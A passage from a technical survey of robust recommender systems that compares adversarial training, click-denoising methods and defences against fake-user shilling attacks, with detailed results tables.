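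Wide coverage does not by itself make recommendations good. Random top-10 lists for LastFM's 2,847 users would contain about 19,000 different items, and some of the variety in an overfitted model's recommendations may be noise. Anelli and colleagues' novelty measure, which counts only relevant recommendations, rose from 0.514 to 0.599 on LastFM and hardly changed on MovieLens-1M. So whether novelty falls depends on whether the measure counts only relevant items.

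Some evidence suggests that APR ranks unpopular items better when they are what the user wants. In Merra's results on MovieLens-1M, nDCG rose from 0.054 to 0.172 for the least popular quarter of films and from 0.300 to 0.334 for the most popular quarter. These group scores do not average to the overall nDCG of about 0.045, so they must be calculated differently and can only be compared safely within a group. On LastFM, the least popular quarter scored zero with either method. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* also reports gains on Gowalla and Amazon-Book for items with few interactions, but its lowest group includes every item with fewer than 100. The average Gowalla place has only 25 interactions, so that group covers most of the catalogue and provides little evidence about obscure places.

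Both findings can be true, because APR may recommend a user's obscure favourite more often and still fill the rest of the list with the same popular items. An operator who values variety would need to measure it separately, since a higher hit ratio does not guarantee it.

### SharpCF and the cost of training

APR computes gradients twice in every training step, once to find the perturbation and once to update the model. SharpCF, the method introduced in *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, is designed to get the same benefit from a single gradient computation per step.

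It begins by dropping a part of APR. In tests on four datasets with ε = 0.5, accuracy generally improved as the weight of the adversarial loss increased to about 100, then levelled off. Training on the adversarial loss alone was about as accurate as training on both. What remains can be split into the ordinary loss and a sharpness term, which is how much the loss can rise within the budget:

$$R(\Theta)=\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L(\Theta+\Delta)-L(\Theta)\approx\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla L(\Theta)\rVert$$

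Sharpness-aware minimisation keeps this quantity small. Its approximate value depends only on the length of the gradient, but minimising that length directly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. SharpCF instead penalises quick changes in the loss from one training pass to the next. An ordinary step of size α lowers the loss by about α‖∇L‖², so the loss changes quickly where it is steep, and the penalty should steer the model away from those regions.

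BPR draws new comparison items on every pass, which makes it awkward to compare losses over time. SharpCF therefore compares only the scores of items that users chose. For a batch *B* of such user-item pairs at pass *e*, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SharpCF}}=L_{\text{BPR}}+\frac{\lambda}{|B|}\sum_{(u,i)\in B}\big(\hat{x}_{ui}^{(e)}-\hat{x}_{ui}^{(e-3)}\big)^2$$

where λ is the weight of the new penalty. If Ana's score for the thriller rose from 2.0 to 2.6 over three passes, that pair would add 0.36 to the sum. The penalty starts after 200 passes of ordinary training, and the program has to store the old scores, which for Amazon-Book means up to nine million numbers.

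SharpCF's derivation replaces the sharpness term first with a change in loss and then with a change in scores. The final formula therefore involves no search for a harmful perturbation, and SharpCF is better understood as a method that slows training by penalizing changes in scores. Too strong a penalty reduces accuracy, which was best with λ around 0.1 or 1 and dropped quickly at 10.

The table gives the recall and the time per pass on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, all with MF.

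| Dataset | Recall@20: BPR | APR | SharpCF | Seconds per pass: BPR | APR | SharpCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.303 | 0.313 | 0.318 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 17.1 |
| Gowalla | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.184 | 28.3 | 50.1 | 28.7 |
| Yelp2018 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 45.8 | 88.6 | 46.1 |
| Amazon-Book | 0.037 | 0.042 | 0.045 | 127.8 | 230.1 | 128.9 |

APR took 77 to 93 per cent longer to train than BPR, and SharpCF at most 4 per cent longer. SharpCF's time saving is convincing, but its accuracy advantage is less so because it did not hold up well in another team's experiments. On clean Gowalla data, Zhang and colleagues measured an HR@20 of 13.20 per cent for SharpCF and 13.06 for APR, but SharpCF's NDCG@20 was lower, at 10.02 against 10.65. On Yelp2018, APR scored higher on both measures.

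They also found that SharpCF trained unstably on LightGCN and on the MIND dataset, and left those results out. The original SharpCF paper described the method as compatible with graph models but tested it only on MF. A likely reason for the instability is that LightGCN mixes many embeddings into each score, so a score can change for reasons unrelated to how well the model fits that user-item pair. Nobody has tested this explanation.

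*Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* plots the loss as the trained parameters move along a random direction, as further evidence that APR and SharpCF find flatter regions. The curve is steeper for BPR than for either method. But random directions did fairly little harm in the 2018 perturbation tests, so the plots provide little evidence about the worst case. The paper also adapts a known bound, under which the loss on new data is at most the worst perturbed training loss plus a term that grows with the size of the embeddings. APR lengthens the embeddings, which increases the second term.

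### Better accuracy and fake users

That bound assumes that the training data and the new data come from the same source. A clean-data test, which hides some of the genuine users' interactions and trains on the rest, makes the same assumption. Fake users violate this assumption because they appear in the training data, but the operator doesn't want to predict their next choices.

Fake profiles also differ from the chance patterns that regularisation suppresses. On Gowalla, adding fake users equal to one per cent of the real users gives a shared target about 300 consistent interactions, twelve times the average place's total. A model that generalises well may learn this pattern more readily than one that fits noise.

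With MF on Gowalla, SharpCF raised HR@20 on clean data from 11.35 to 13.20 per cent. But when Zhang and colleagues added fake users with the Rev attack, T-HR@50 was worse with SharpCF, at 0.350 per cent compared with 0.246 without it. The results varied a good deal between runs, but the averages were also worse under the other three attacks. On Yelp2018, SharpCF made almost no difference under any of the four attacks.

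A gain in accuracy removes one objection to adversarial training, that the defence would make users' everyday recommendations worse. It does not replace a test with fake users, and APR's preference for popular items complicates that test. If a model rarely recommends obscure items to anyone, an obscure target will have a low T-HR even if the model has learned all the false preferences in the fake profiles.

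## Tests with unreliable clicks: denoising implicit feedback

Genuine users also produce misleading data. Someone may tap a headline by accident, or buy a jacket and return it, and the server logs the same click or purchase as it would for a satisfied customer. Let $\bar y_{ui}=1$ if user $u$ has a recorded interaction with item $i$, and $y^*_{ui}=1$ if the user likes or would like the item, with each equal to 0 otherwise. In these examples, the interaction is a false positive, meaning that it was recorded but the user does not like the item ($\bar y_{ui}=1$, $y^*_{ui}=0$). A false negative is an item that the user would like but has not interacted with ($\bar y_{ui}=0$, $y^*_{ui}=1$), often because the system never showed it to them.

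Most denoising methods deal only with false positives. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) do so in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* because recorded interactions are much scarcer than missing ones, so an error among them does more damage.

### Deciding which clicks are false

Experimenters can't observe real preference directly, so they usually infer it from the rating a user gave afterwards. On Yelp and on Amazon-book, a dataset of book purchases, Wang and colleagues count an interaction as false if the user gave fewer than three stars out of five. The Norwegian news site Adressa has no ratings, so they use dwell time instead and count a click as false if the reader left the article within ten seconds. They train their models on all the interactions, true and false, but test them only on the true ones.

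| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa | 212,231 | 6,596 | 419,491 | 59.0 |
| Amazon-book | 80,464 | 98,663 | 2,714,021 | 7.3 |
| Yelp | 45,548 | 57,396 | 1,672,520 | 15.6 |

A low rating is an imperfect sign of a false click, because a reader who gives a novel two stars probably wanted to read it. The cut-off is also arbitrary. On MovieLens-100K, *Self-Guided Learning to Denoise for Robust Recommendation* (Gao, Du and colleagues, 2022) treats ratings below three as noise, while *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (Zeng, Lu and Zhang, 2026) treats all ratings below five as noise. Only the first study would count a four-star rating as a genuine preference.

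Dwell time can also be unreliable. Ten seconds may be long enough to read a short news item, and a page left open unattended looks like careful reading. The ten-second rule classifies most Adressa clicks as false positives, although Wang and colleagues assume that false positives are a minority of the data.

Ratings are also missing for much of what people do online. Many users give no further feedback after watching a film or buying a product, as Wang, Feng and colleagues point out in *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021).

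Other experimenters add false interactions themselves, so that they know which ones are false. *Personalized Denoising Implicit Feedback for Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds random ones. These are probably easier to detect than natural false clicks, because a random item is usually far from a user's tastes, while a natural false click starts with something that caught the user's eye. Such a test also counts the natural false clicks already in the data as normal.

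To measure the harm from false positives, Wang and colleagues trained NeuMF, a model that combines matrix factorization with a small neural network, both with and without them. On Adressa, recall@20 was 0.404 without the false clicks and 0.308 with them. On Amazon-book, it was 0.0293 without them and 0.0265 with them. Part of the Adressa gap comes from the design of the test, because the same ten-second rule selected both the clean training clicks and the test clicks. A model trained on long reads has an advantage at predicting long reads, whether or not the readers liked them.

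### Dropping or down-weighting high-loss clicks

Wang and colleagues' Adaptive Denoising Training (ADT) needs no ratings or dwell times during training. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which, unlike BPR, gives every interaction its own loss. The model predicts the probability $\hat y_{ui}$ that user $u$ will interact with item $i$. The loss is $-\ln\hat y_{ui}$ for a recorded interaction and $-\ln(1-\hat y_{ui})$ for a missing one.

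ADT relies on the observation that models learn to fit true clicks before false ones. When NeuMF was trained on Adressa, the false clicks had clearly higher losses than the true ones during the first 1,000 steps, but both had similarly low losses by the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that an item the user dislikes resembles the items the user ignored, so the model can fit a click on it only as an exception. A model with enough parameters eventually memorises these exceptions, and its recommendations get worse.

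The first version of ADT, the truncated loss, leaves out the clicks with the highest losses:

1. Draw a batch of recorded interactions and an equal number of missing ones.
2. Compute the losses and set aside the recorded interactions with the highest ones, up to the current drop rate.
3. Update the model on the rest of the batch.
4. Raise the drop rate slightly and draw the next batch.

After *t* steps the drop rate is

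$$d(t)=\min(c\,t,\ d_{\max})$$

where *c* sets how fast it grows and $d_{\max}$ is its ceiling. It starts at zero because an untrained model's losses carry no information about which clicks are false. The algorithm applies the rate to the whole batch, half of which consists of missing interactions, so a rate of 20 per cent removes 40 per cent of the recorded ones. In tests with GMF, a variant of matrix factorization that learns how much each position in the embeddings should count, ceilings between 10 and 30 per cent worked best. Above 40 per cent, accuracy fell sharply.

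The second version, the reweighted loss, keeps every click but multiplies its loss by a power of the prediction:

$$L_{\text{R}}(u,i)=\hat y_{ui}^{\,\beta}\,(-\ln \hat y_{ui})$$

With β = 0 this is the ordinary loss, and a larger β reduces the influence of high-loss clicks. If the model gives one click a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, so the second counts 22 times as much as the first. With β = 1, the weighted losses are 0.095 and 0.230, and the second counts only 2.4 times as much.

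However, the size of a training step depends on the slope of the loss, so we need the slope to judge how strong β = 1 is. If the model uses the function σ from the BPR loss to turn a raw score into a probability, a click without weighting moves its raw score in proportion to $1-\hat y_{ui}$. Wang and colleagues hold the weight fixed when they compute the slope, so weighting multiplies this quantity by the weight.

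| | Click predicted at 0.9 | Click predicted at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, no weighting | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Loss, β = 1 | 0.095 | 0.230 |
| Loss, β = 0.2 | 0.103 | 1.453 |
| Slope, no weighting | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Slope, β = 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Slope, β = 0.2 | 0.098 | 0.568 |

With β = 1, a surprising click has no more effect on training than an expected one. In the original experiments, mild down-weighting worked best, with β between 0.15 and 0.3. These values reduce a surprising click's influence by about a third to a half.

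Wang and colleagues tested both versions with GMF, NeuMF and CDAE, a network that reconstructs a user's record from a deliberately corrupted copy. Averaged over the three datasets and several accuracy measures, truncation improved GMF by 8.1 per cent, NeuMF by 13.0 and CDAE by 5.4. Reweighting improved them by 5.1, 14.4 and 2.5 per cent. The gains were largest on Amazon-book and smallest on Adressa, where most of the clicks were false.

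These gains are small compared with the harm ADT is meant to undo. On Adressa, truncation raised NeuMF's recall@20 from 0.308 to 0.316, closing 8 per cent of the gap to the 0.404 achieved by training without false clicks. It closed about two thirds of the gap on NDCG@20. But the 2021 follow-up reports a recall of 0.3159 and an NDCG of 0.1886 for ordinary training, almost the same as the 2020 scores with truncation (0.3158 and 0.1885). Comparing runs from two papers is risky, but these scores suggest that changing how the ordinary model is trained could matter as much as denoising.

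Truncation is also imprecise. With GMF on Amazon-book, it removed nearly half of the false purchases, but only about 10 per cent of the purchases it removed were false. False purchases make up 7.3 per cent of that dataset, so truncation must have discarded roughly a third of all purchases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the low precision and conclude that denoising is worth the loss of many clean interactions. Part of the benefit may come from training on fewer hard examples, whether or not they are false.

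An operator with some ratings can combine them with ADT. In the 2021 follow-up, Wang and colleagues train on the ratings before or after ADT, or use them at recommendation time to adjust predictions for users with little data. They report that all three strategies improve on ADT alone.

### Hard but genuine clicks

The main objection to ADT is that a click can have a high loss and still be genuine. If Ana buys thrillers and one book on beekeeping, the beekeeping book will be hard for the model to predict, even if it is her favourite. Dropping such clicks removes information that the model cannot get from low-loss clicks.

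Gao and colleagues tried to keep these clicks by learning the weights instead of fixing a formula in advance. Their method, self-guided denoising learning (SGDL), first collects clicks that the model learns early, then uses them to decide how much weight to give the others.

1. Train normally and rank all items for each user after every pass. A click counts as memorised if its item is among the user's top *N* in most of the recent passes, where *N* is the number of items in the user's record.
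2. Estimate the share of false clicks by fitting two bell curves to the losses and treating the curve with the higher mean as noise. End the first phase when there are as many memorised clicks as estimated genuine ones.
3. Continue training on all clicks, with weights from a small neural network that takes a click's loss as its input. Before each real update, make a trial update and adjust the weighting network so that the trial would have lowered the loss on the memorised clicks.
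4. Use another small network to choose which memorised clicks to rely on, because some of them are false.

Unlike ADT's weights, the weights that SGDL learned on MovieLens-100K rise with the loss at first, level off and then drop steeply, so moderately hard clicks count the most. In that test, almost all the large weights belonged to genuine clicks. But SGDL only partly answers the objection, because its weighting network's only input is the loss. If Ana's beekeeping book and an accidental click have the same loss, they get the same weight.

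An ablation (a test with one part of the method removed) gives better evidence that hard clicks matter. When Gao and colleagues used only the memorised clicks in the second phase, NeuMF and LightGCN were about as accurate as with ordinary training. Almost all the benefit came from training on the remaining clicks with suitable weights.

The full method raised NeuMF's recall@20 by 2.6 per cent on Adressa, 5.8 per cent on MovieLens-100K and 19.3 per cent on Yelp. LightGCN gained 15.9, 5.1 and 0.7 per cent on the same datasets. CDAE gained at most 1.6 per cent, and truncation made it slightly worse than ordinary training on Adressa and MovieLens-100K. Gao and colleagues estimate that the second phase takes up to three times as long as normal training. They completed it on Yelp's 1.7 million interactions, but *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) left SGDL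 out of its comparison because it did not finish in a reasonable time on datasets with more than a million interactions.

Losses also differ from user to user. A person with varied tastes may have higher losses on genuine clicks than a predictable person has on false ones, so a single threshold for everyone can remove the wrong clicks. Zhang and colleagues measured this with LightGCN on the news dataset MIND, after adding random interactions equal to 30 per cent of the original ones. They defined a region where the losses of original and added interactions overlap, using quartiles to limit the effect of extreme values. With cross-entropy, 11.9 per cent of the original interactions and 11.5 per cent of the added ones fell in that region. With BPR, the shares were 19.6 and 18.2 per cent. When they compared losses only within each user's record, the shares dropped to 4.3 and 3.2 per cent.

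Their method, PLD (the letters stand for "personal", "loss" and "denoising"), uses these within-user differences to decide which clicks to train on. For each training step it draws a small pool of items at random from the user's record and computes their losses. It then picks one item *i* from the pool *C* with probability

$$P_{ui}=\frac{\exp(-l_{ui}/\tau)}{\sum_{j\in C}\exp(-l_{uj}/\tau)}$$

where $l_{ui}$ is the loss and τ controls how strongly the choice favours low losses. For three items with losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, setting τ = 1 gives probabilities of 42, 38 and 21 per cent. With τ = 0.1 they are 73, 27 and less than 0.1 per cent. A pool of five items and a τ of 0.1 or less gave stable results. Unlike a fixed drop rate, PLD does not discard a set share of clicks from users who have made no false ones.

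Without added noise, PLD raised the recall@20 of MF by 2.3 per cent on Gowalla, 9.0 on Yelp2018 and 16.9 on MIND. For LightGCN, the gains were 1.7, 4.2 and 2.4 per cent. PLD also did best at every level of added noise up to 50 per cent. The test sets contain recorded interactions that were not filtered by rating or dwell time, so the scores measure how well a model predicts behaviour, including false clicks.

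Other teams had less success with PLD. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments with GMF on Amazon-book and Yelp, it scored exactly the same as ordinary training. Liu and colleagues found that it improved GMF on MovieLens-1M but made it slightly worse on Yelp and Amazon-book. Comparing losses within one user's record also doesn't help with an unusual interest. Ana's beekeeping book still has the highest loss in her record, so with a small τ the model would hardly ever train on it.

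Liu and colleagues look for unreliable users and items as well as unreliable clicks. Some people browse aimlessly, and some items attract clicks with misleading titles. On MovieLens-1M, the share of an individual user's or film's interactions that count as false ranges from none to all of them. Their method, EARD (Entity-Aware Reliability-Driven Denoising), recomputes every weight after each training pass:

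1. Give each interaction a base weight equal to the share of all training examples whose loss is at least as high.
2. Average the losses of each user and each item, rank the averages, and turn the ranks into factors between a minimum and a maximum that the operator chooses. The lowest average loss gets the highest factor.
3. Multiply the base weight by the user's factor and the item's factor.

A click with a base weight of 0.8, a user factor of 1.5 and an item factor of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.6. As printed, the formula for the second step gives the highest factor to the highest loss, but Liu and colleagues describe the reverse in their text. The base weight depends only on the order of the losses, so a few extreme values cannot distort it.

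EARD produced much larger gains than ADT. On Yelp it raised recall@50 from 0.102 to 0.138 with GMF, from 0.088 to 0.131 with NeuMF and from 0.117 to 0.156 with CDAE. On MovieLens-1M the gains were between 5 and 10 per cent. EARD used 5 to 15 per cent more memory than ordinary training.

How much of this gain comes from user and item reliability depends on the model. With GMF on Yelp, the base weight alone reached 0.1373 and the full method 0.1375, so the user and item factors added almost nothing. With NeuMF, the base weight alone reached 0.104, and the factors supplied more than half of the total gain. Ranking the losses therefore matters at least as much as the user and item reliability that EARD is named for. One risk is that the item factor lowers the weight of all clicks on a niche item, including genuine ones, if the model finds the item hard to learn because few people have clicked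 on it.

### Niche items and better baselines

Zeng and colleagues examine that risk for loss-based denoising in general. They divide the recorded interactions into those with popular items (the "head") and those with niche items (the "tail"), and compare how much each group contributes to training:

$$B=\frac{P(\text{head})\ \bar w_{\text{head}}}{P(\text{tail})\ \bar w_{\text{tail}}}$$

*P* is a group's share of the interactions and $\bar w$ is its average weight. If 80 per cent of the interactions are with popular items and every weight is 1, *B* is 4. If denoising reduces the average weight to 0.9 for popular items and 0.6 for niche ones, *B* rises to 6.

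They prove that *B* always rises when two conditions hold: the weights fall as the loss rises, and the loss distribution is higher for niche items than for popular ones. Most loss-based methods meet the first condition by design, but the second depends on the data. Zeng and colleagues show the second for GMF on Yelp early in training, where the losses of genuine clicks on niche items overlapped with those of false clicks and could be even higher. They present this as an illustration and do not claim it holds for every dataset.

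Their remedy, Popularity-Aware Denoising (PAD), weakens the denoising for less popular items:

$$w_{ui}=(1-s_i)+s_i\,\hat y_{ui}^{\,\beta},\qquad s_i=\left(\frac{\text{pop}_i}{\text{pop}_{\max}}\right)^{\eta}$$

Here $\text{pop}_i$ is the item's popularity and $\text{pop}_{\max}$ is that of the most popular item. Zeng and colleagues mostly use β = 0.2 and η = 0.5. With these values, a click predicted at 0.1 gets a weight of 0.63 on the most popular item. On an item with a hundredth of that popularity, $s_i$ is 0.1 and the weight is 0.96. This protects Ana's beekeeping book, but it would also protect fake users' clicks promoting an obscure item.

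In experiments with PAD, earlier denoising methods often recommended fewer different items than ordinary training and spread recommendations less evenly across items. PAD usually reversed some of this decline. It also raised GMF's recall@50 by 12 per cent on Amazon-book and 13 per cent on Yelp, compared with no denoising.

With LightGCN, however, ordinary training was better on most measures on both datasets. On Yelp, PAD reduced recall@50 from 0.122 to 0.114, and the reweighted loss reduced it to 0.093. Zeng and colleagues suggest that averaging over the graph already smooths out sparse and noisy signals, so a graph model has less need for denoising.

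Three of the studies used a Yelp dataset of the same size, so their results for the two ADT losses can be compared. The figures are recall@50.

| Study | Model | Training loss | No denoising | Truncated | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | GMF | Cross-entropy | 0.0830 | 0.0871 | 0.0860 |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2026 | GMF | Cross-entropy | 0.0857 | 0.0885 | 0.0868 |
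| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | GMF | Cross-entropy | 0.1020 | 0.0900 | 0.0864 |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2026 | GMF | BPR | 0.1040 | 0.0847 | 0.1017 |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2026 | LightGCN | Cross-entropy | 0.1215 | 0.0989 | 0.0932 |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2026 | LightGCN | BPR | 0.1381 | 0.0770 | 0.1314 |

ADT helps in the two rows with the weakest undenoised model and hurts in the other four. The teams may have split the data differently, and Zeng and colleagues report single estimates without repeated runs. Still, switching GMF from cross-entropy to BPR improved results more than either ADT loss did. An operator with a weak model would probably do better to improve the model first.

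These methods may work poorly with BPR because each BPR loss depends on two items. A click can have a high loss because the user would also like the item it is compared with. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on MIND, truncation reduced MF's recall@20 from 0.066 to 0.036 with BPR but raised it from 0.059 to 0.061 with cross-entropy. PAD is less sensitive to the choice of loss. With BPR on Yelp, it raised GMF's score from 0.104 to 0.112 and left LightGCN's practically unchanged at 0.1382.

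### Labelled noise from simulated users

All these methods infer false clicks from the loss, because ordinary click data do not label them. *ANCHOR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates labelled examples with a language model that imitates users, then trains a separate model, the recogniser, to detect similar interactions in real data.

1. A language model reads the titles and descriptions of the items in a user's record and writes a profile of the user's tastes and habits.
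2. A LightGCN model trained on past data supplies a list of recommendations. The language model picks items from it that this user might click for reasons other than preference. Separate instructions cover accidental clicks, curiosity, catchy titles, popularity and a prominent position in the list.
3. The language model also picks borderline items, which look like the user's taste but would not satisfy it. The recogniser scores them, and the language model uses the scores to choose harder ones in the next round.
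4. The recogniser trains on the simulated clicks as false examples and on the same users' recorded clicks as genuine ones. Its inputs are embeddings learned from behaviour and embeddings of the text.
5. The recogniser scores the whole real record. ANCHOR removes the interactions that score above a threshold and trains the recommender on the rest.

The simulation covers a sample of users, for example 1,000, so the operator does not have to run the language model on every user. Four rounds of borderline cases were enough.

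ANCHOR raised LightGCN's recall@10 from 0.214 to 0.251 on the book dataset DBbook2014, from 0.067 to 0.108 on Book-Crossing and from 0.156 to 0.202 on MovieLens-1M. With both LightGCN and GMF, it beat the truncated loss and the other denoising methods in the comparison on all three datasets. It stayed ahead when Li and colleagues added noisy interactions equal to 5 to 20 per cent of the training data.

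A recogniser trained on poor examples does more harm than good. When Li and colleagues trained it on random items instead of simulated clicks, recall fell to 0.196, 0.054 and 0.144, below LightGCN with no denoising. On Book-Crossing, about three fifths of the gain depended on the borderline cases. The recommender can also use these cases as examples of what not to recommend, so the improvement does not come only from cleaning the click data.

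It is less clear that ANCHOR detects clicks that users regret. The recogniser's genuine examples are recorded clicks, some of which are false. Its false examples are unclicked items from a list of good recommendations, some of which the user might have liked. The recogniser may therefore partly learn to separate recorded clicks from plausible items the user did not click. The test has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues do not use ratings as preference labels, so recommending a film counts as a success even if the user gave it one star. A test set restricted to well-rated items would provide more direct evidence.

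### New videos on a live platform

New items are an extreme case of the niche-item problem, since the model has hardly any data on them. In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) study them at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform where users upload tens of millions of videos a day. They count a video as new if it is at most 24 hours old and has fewer than 50,000 views. A new video's embedding is poorly trained, so even genuine clicks on it tend to have high losses, and a loss-based method would treat them as noise.

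New videos also seem to attract more unreliable feedback than established ones. Chen and colleagues report that the top tenth of videos by clickbait score contained 37.7 per cent more new videos than the bottom tenth. In a million user sessions, the share of new videos in the last three positions was 28.3 per cent higher than in the first three. People who scroll quickly may miss a video in those last positions that they would have liked, and the system then records a false negative. Both figures measure conditions that make errors likely, not the errors themselves.

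Their method, DIF, corrects the recorded label instead of dropping the click, so it can deal with both kinds of error. It finds established videos with similar pictures, sound or text and uses the model's predictions for those:

1. Retrieve the most similar videos among those with more than 50,000 views.
2. Take the dot product of the user's embedding with each of their embeddings, and average the results with more weight on closer matches. This average, $p_{ui}$, is an estimate of the user's interest in the new video.
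3. Compute an uncertainty $t_{ui}$ by multiplying the cross-entropy loss of the recorded label by a factor that is close to 1 for a new video and shrinks towards 0 as the video collects interactions. Keep the result below 1.
4. Replace the recorded label $\bar y_{ui}$ with a mixture of the two:

$$y^{c}_{ui}=\frac{t_{ui}}{1+t_{ui}}\,p_{ui}+\frac{1}{1+t_{ui}}\,\bar y_{ui}$$

Suppose a user clicks on a new video that the model predicted at 0.5, and similar videos suggest an interest of only 0.2. The loss is 0.693, so a newness factor of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.62 and a corrected label of 0.69 instead of 1. For an established video with a factor of 0.01, the corrected label would be 0.99. Because the uncertainty stays below 1, the recorded label always gets more than half the weight.

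The method relies on people having stable tastes and on similar content appealing to the same people. A clickbait video can look very much like a good one. The estimate from similar videos would then be too high, and DIF would barely correct a false click.

Kuaishou has deployed DIF in the stage of its system that selects candidate videos for later ranking. The system learns continuously from tens of billions of log entries a day, so DIF has to fetch similar videos and their current embeddings during training. Chen and colleagues report that DIF significantly improved several commercial measures for new videos. This is stronger evidence of practical value than a test on a public dataset, because real users responded to the changed recommendations. But DIF also gives the model information about similar videos, which would help with new items even if every click were genuine. We therefore cannot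 tell from the commercial results how much of the benefit came from correcting false labels.

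## Fake-user tests of embedding perturbation and denoising

Testing whether a defence keeps a promoted item out of people's recommendations requires adding fake users to the training data, retraining the model with and without the defence, and counting how many genuine users are shown the item. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on APR, SharpCF and several other defences in *Improving the Shortest Plank*.

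### The shared experiment

Zhang and colleagues used three public datasets and removed users and items with fewer than ten interactions. They always added one fake user for every 100 genuine users.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions | Fake users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (check-ins) | 29,858 | 40,981 | 1,027,370 | 299 |
| Yelp2018 (businesses) | 31,668 | 38,048 | 1,561,406 | 317 |
| MIND (news) | 141,920 | 36,214 | 20,693,122 | 1,419 |

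Each test followed the same steps:

1. Set aside 20 per cent of each user's interactions for measuring recommendation quality.
2. Pick five unpopular target items that appear in nobody's top 50.
3. Create the fake profiles with the random, bandwagon, DP or Rev attack. The attacker cannot see inside the model.
4. Train MF or LightGCN on the genuine and fake profiles together, with or without a defence.
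5. Measure T-HR@50.

Because the targets start at zero, the results don't mix the attack's effect with the items' existing popularity. The Rev attack ran out of memory on MIND, which leaves 22 combinations of dataset, model and attack. A companion paper by the same team, *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), reprints most of the results and states that each figure is the average of five runs.

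### APR against four attacks

The table gives T-HR@50 in per cent, first without a defence and then with APR.

| Dataset | Model | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | MF | 0.148 → 0.201 | 0.120 → 0.184 | 0.201 → 0.034 | 0.246 → 0.261 |
| Gowalla | LightGCN | 0.234 → 0.090 | 0.639 → 0.332 | 0.231 → 0.190 | 0.718 → 0.655 |
| Yelp2018 | MF | 0.035 → 0.012 | 0.073 → 0.057 | 0.223 → 0.185 | 0.153 → 0.098 |
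| Yelp2018 | LightGCN | 0.381 → 0.291 | 1.286 → 1.052 | 0.451 → 0.370 | 1.761 → 1.139 |
| MIND | MF | 0.032 → 0.083 | 0.169 → 0.068 | 0.023 → 0.008 | – |
| MIND | LightGCN | 0.056 → 0.053 | 0.149 → 0.091 | 0.006 → 0.006 | – |

By these averages, APR lowered attack success in 17 of the 22 comparisons, left it unchanged in one and raised it in four, all four with MF. The median change was a reduction of about a fifth. In the 2018 embedding tests on Gowalla, APR prevented almost nine tenths of the damage at the perturbation budget used in training. So training against perturbed embeddings usually gives some protection against fake users, but much less than it gives against perturbed embeddings.

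The effect also depends heavily on the attack. On Gowalla with MF, the DP attack put each target in front of about 60 users without APR and 10 with it. The random attack reached about 44 users without APR and 60 with it.

The results varied a good deal across only five runs. As a rough check, we can compare the ranges within one standard deviation of each average. For the random attack on Gowalla with MF, the range is 0.118 to 0.178 per cent without APR and 0.110 to 0.292 per cent with it, so the apparent rise may be chance. The ranges don't overlap in only eight of the 22 comparisons. APR lowered attack success in seven of these and raised it in the other, the random attack on MIND with MF, where the number of users reached per target rose from about 45 to 118.

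The undefended models' results on Gowalla are also a problem. MF's unexplained gain in quality under the DP attack recurs under Rev, and in the companion paper LightGCN's NDCG@20 rises from about 8.3 per cent to above 10 under the same two attacks. If the settings differed between tests, that could affect the attack results as well as the quality. In the 2025 version of their survey, Zhang and colleagues note that if MF trains for too many passes, the targets' scores become too low to compare defences. The discrepancy doesn't consistently favour APR, which did worse than the undefended model under the random and bandwagon attacks with MF but better with LightGCN. On Yelp2018, where undefended MF had similar quality in every test, APR weakened all four attacks by 17 to 66 per cent.

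SharpCF is about as accurate as APR on clean Gowalla data but much less robust to the DP attack. With MF, it raised T-HR@50 under that attack from 0.201 to 0.303 per cent, while APR lowered it to 0.034 per cent, so the attack reached about nine times as many people with SharpCF as with APR. Under the random and bandwagon attacks, SharpCF scored 0.204 and 0.169 per cent, close to APR.

### Other models and another team

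The companion paper adds a third model, NeuMF. On Gowalla, APR lowered the success rate of the random attack from 0.404 to 0.094 per cent and that of the bandwagon attack from 0.887 to 0.477 per cent. It barely changed the success rate of the DP attack, but it doubled that of the Rev attack from 0.210 to 0.426 per cent, or from about 63 to 127 users per target. The error ranges for the Rev attack do not overlap, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

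In their survey, Zhang and colleagues also tried APR on SASRec, a sequential model that uses the order of a person's past clicks to predict the next one. They ran the bandwagon attack on MIND and measured the target's NDCG@20. APR reduced this score from 0.055 to 0.026 per cent with MF, but raised it slightly with SASRec, from 0.083 to 0.088 per cent. The quality of SASRec's clean recommendations also fell, from 6.50 to 6.14 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that perturbing the parameters disrupts how a sequential model predicts.

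All these results come from one team. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), by different authors, provides some independent evidence, although it tests PamaCF, a variant of APR that adjusts the perturbation size for each user. It uses LightGCN and BPR-trained MF on MovieLens-1M, with fake users equal to 1 per cent of the genuine ones. PamaCF lowered the targets' hit rate in all 12 comparisons, by between 3 and 19 per cent. These hit rates include recommendations the targets would have received without an attack, so PamaCF may have removed a larger share of the hits the attack added. The test supports the general idea that perturbing embeddings helps, but it is not a replication of the APR results.

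### Why the protection is only partial

In the companion paper, Zhang and colleagues explain why protection might carry over. They argue that every attack makes the recommendations less accurate for the user. Fake users affect a recommender mainly by changing its embeddings, so a model that stays accurate when its embeddings shift should resist the attack.

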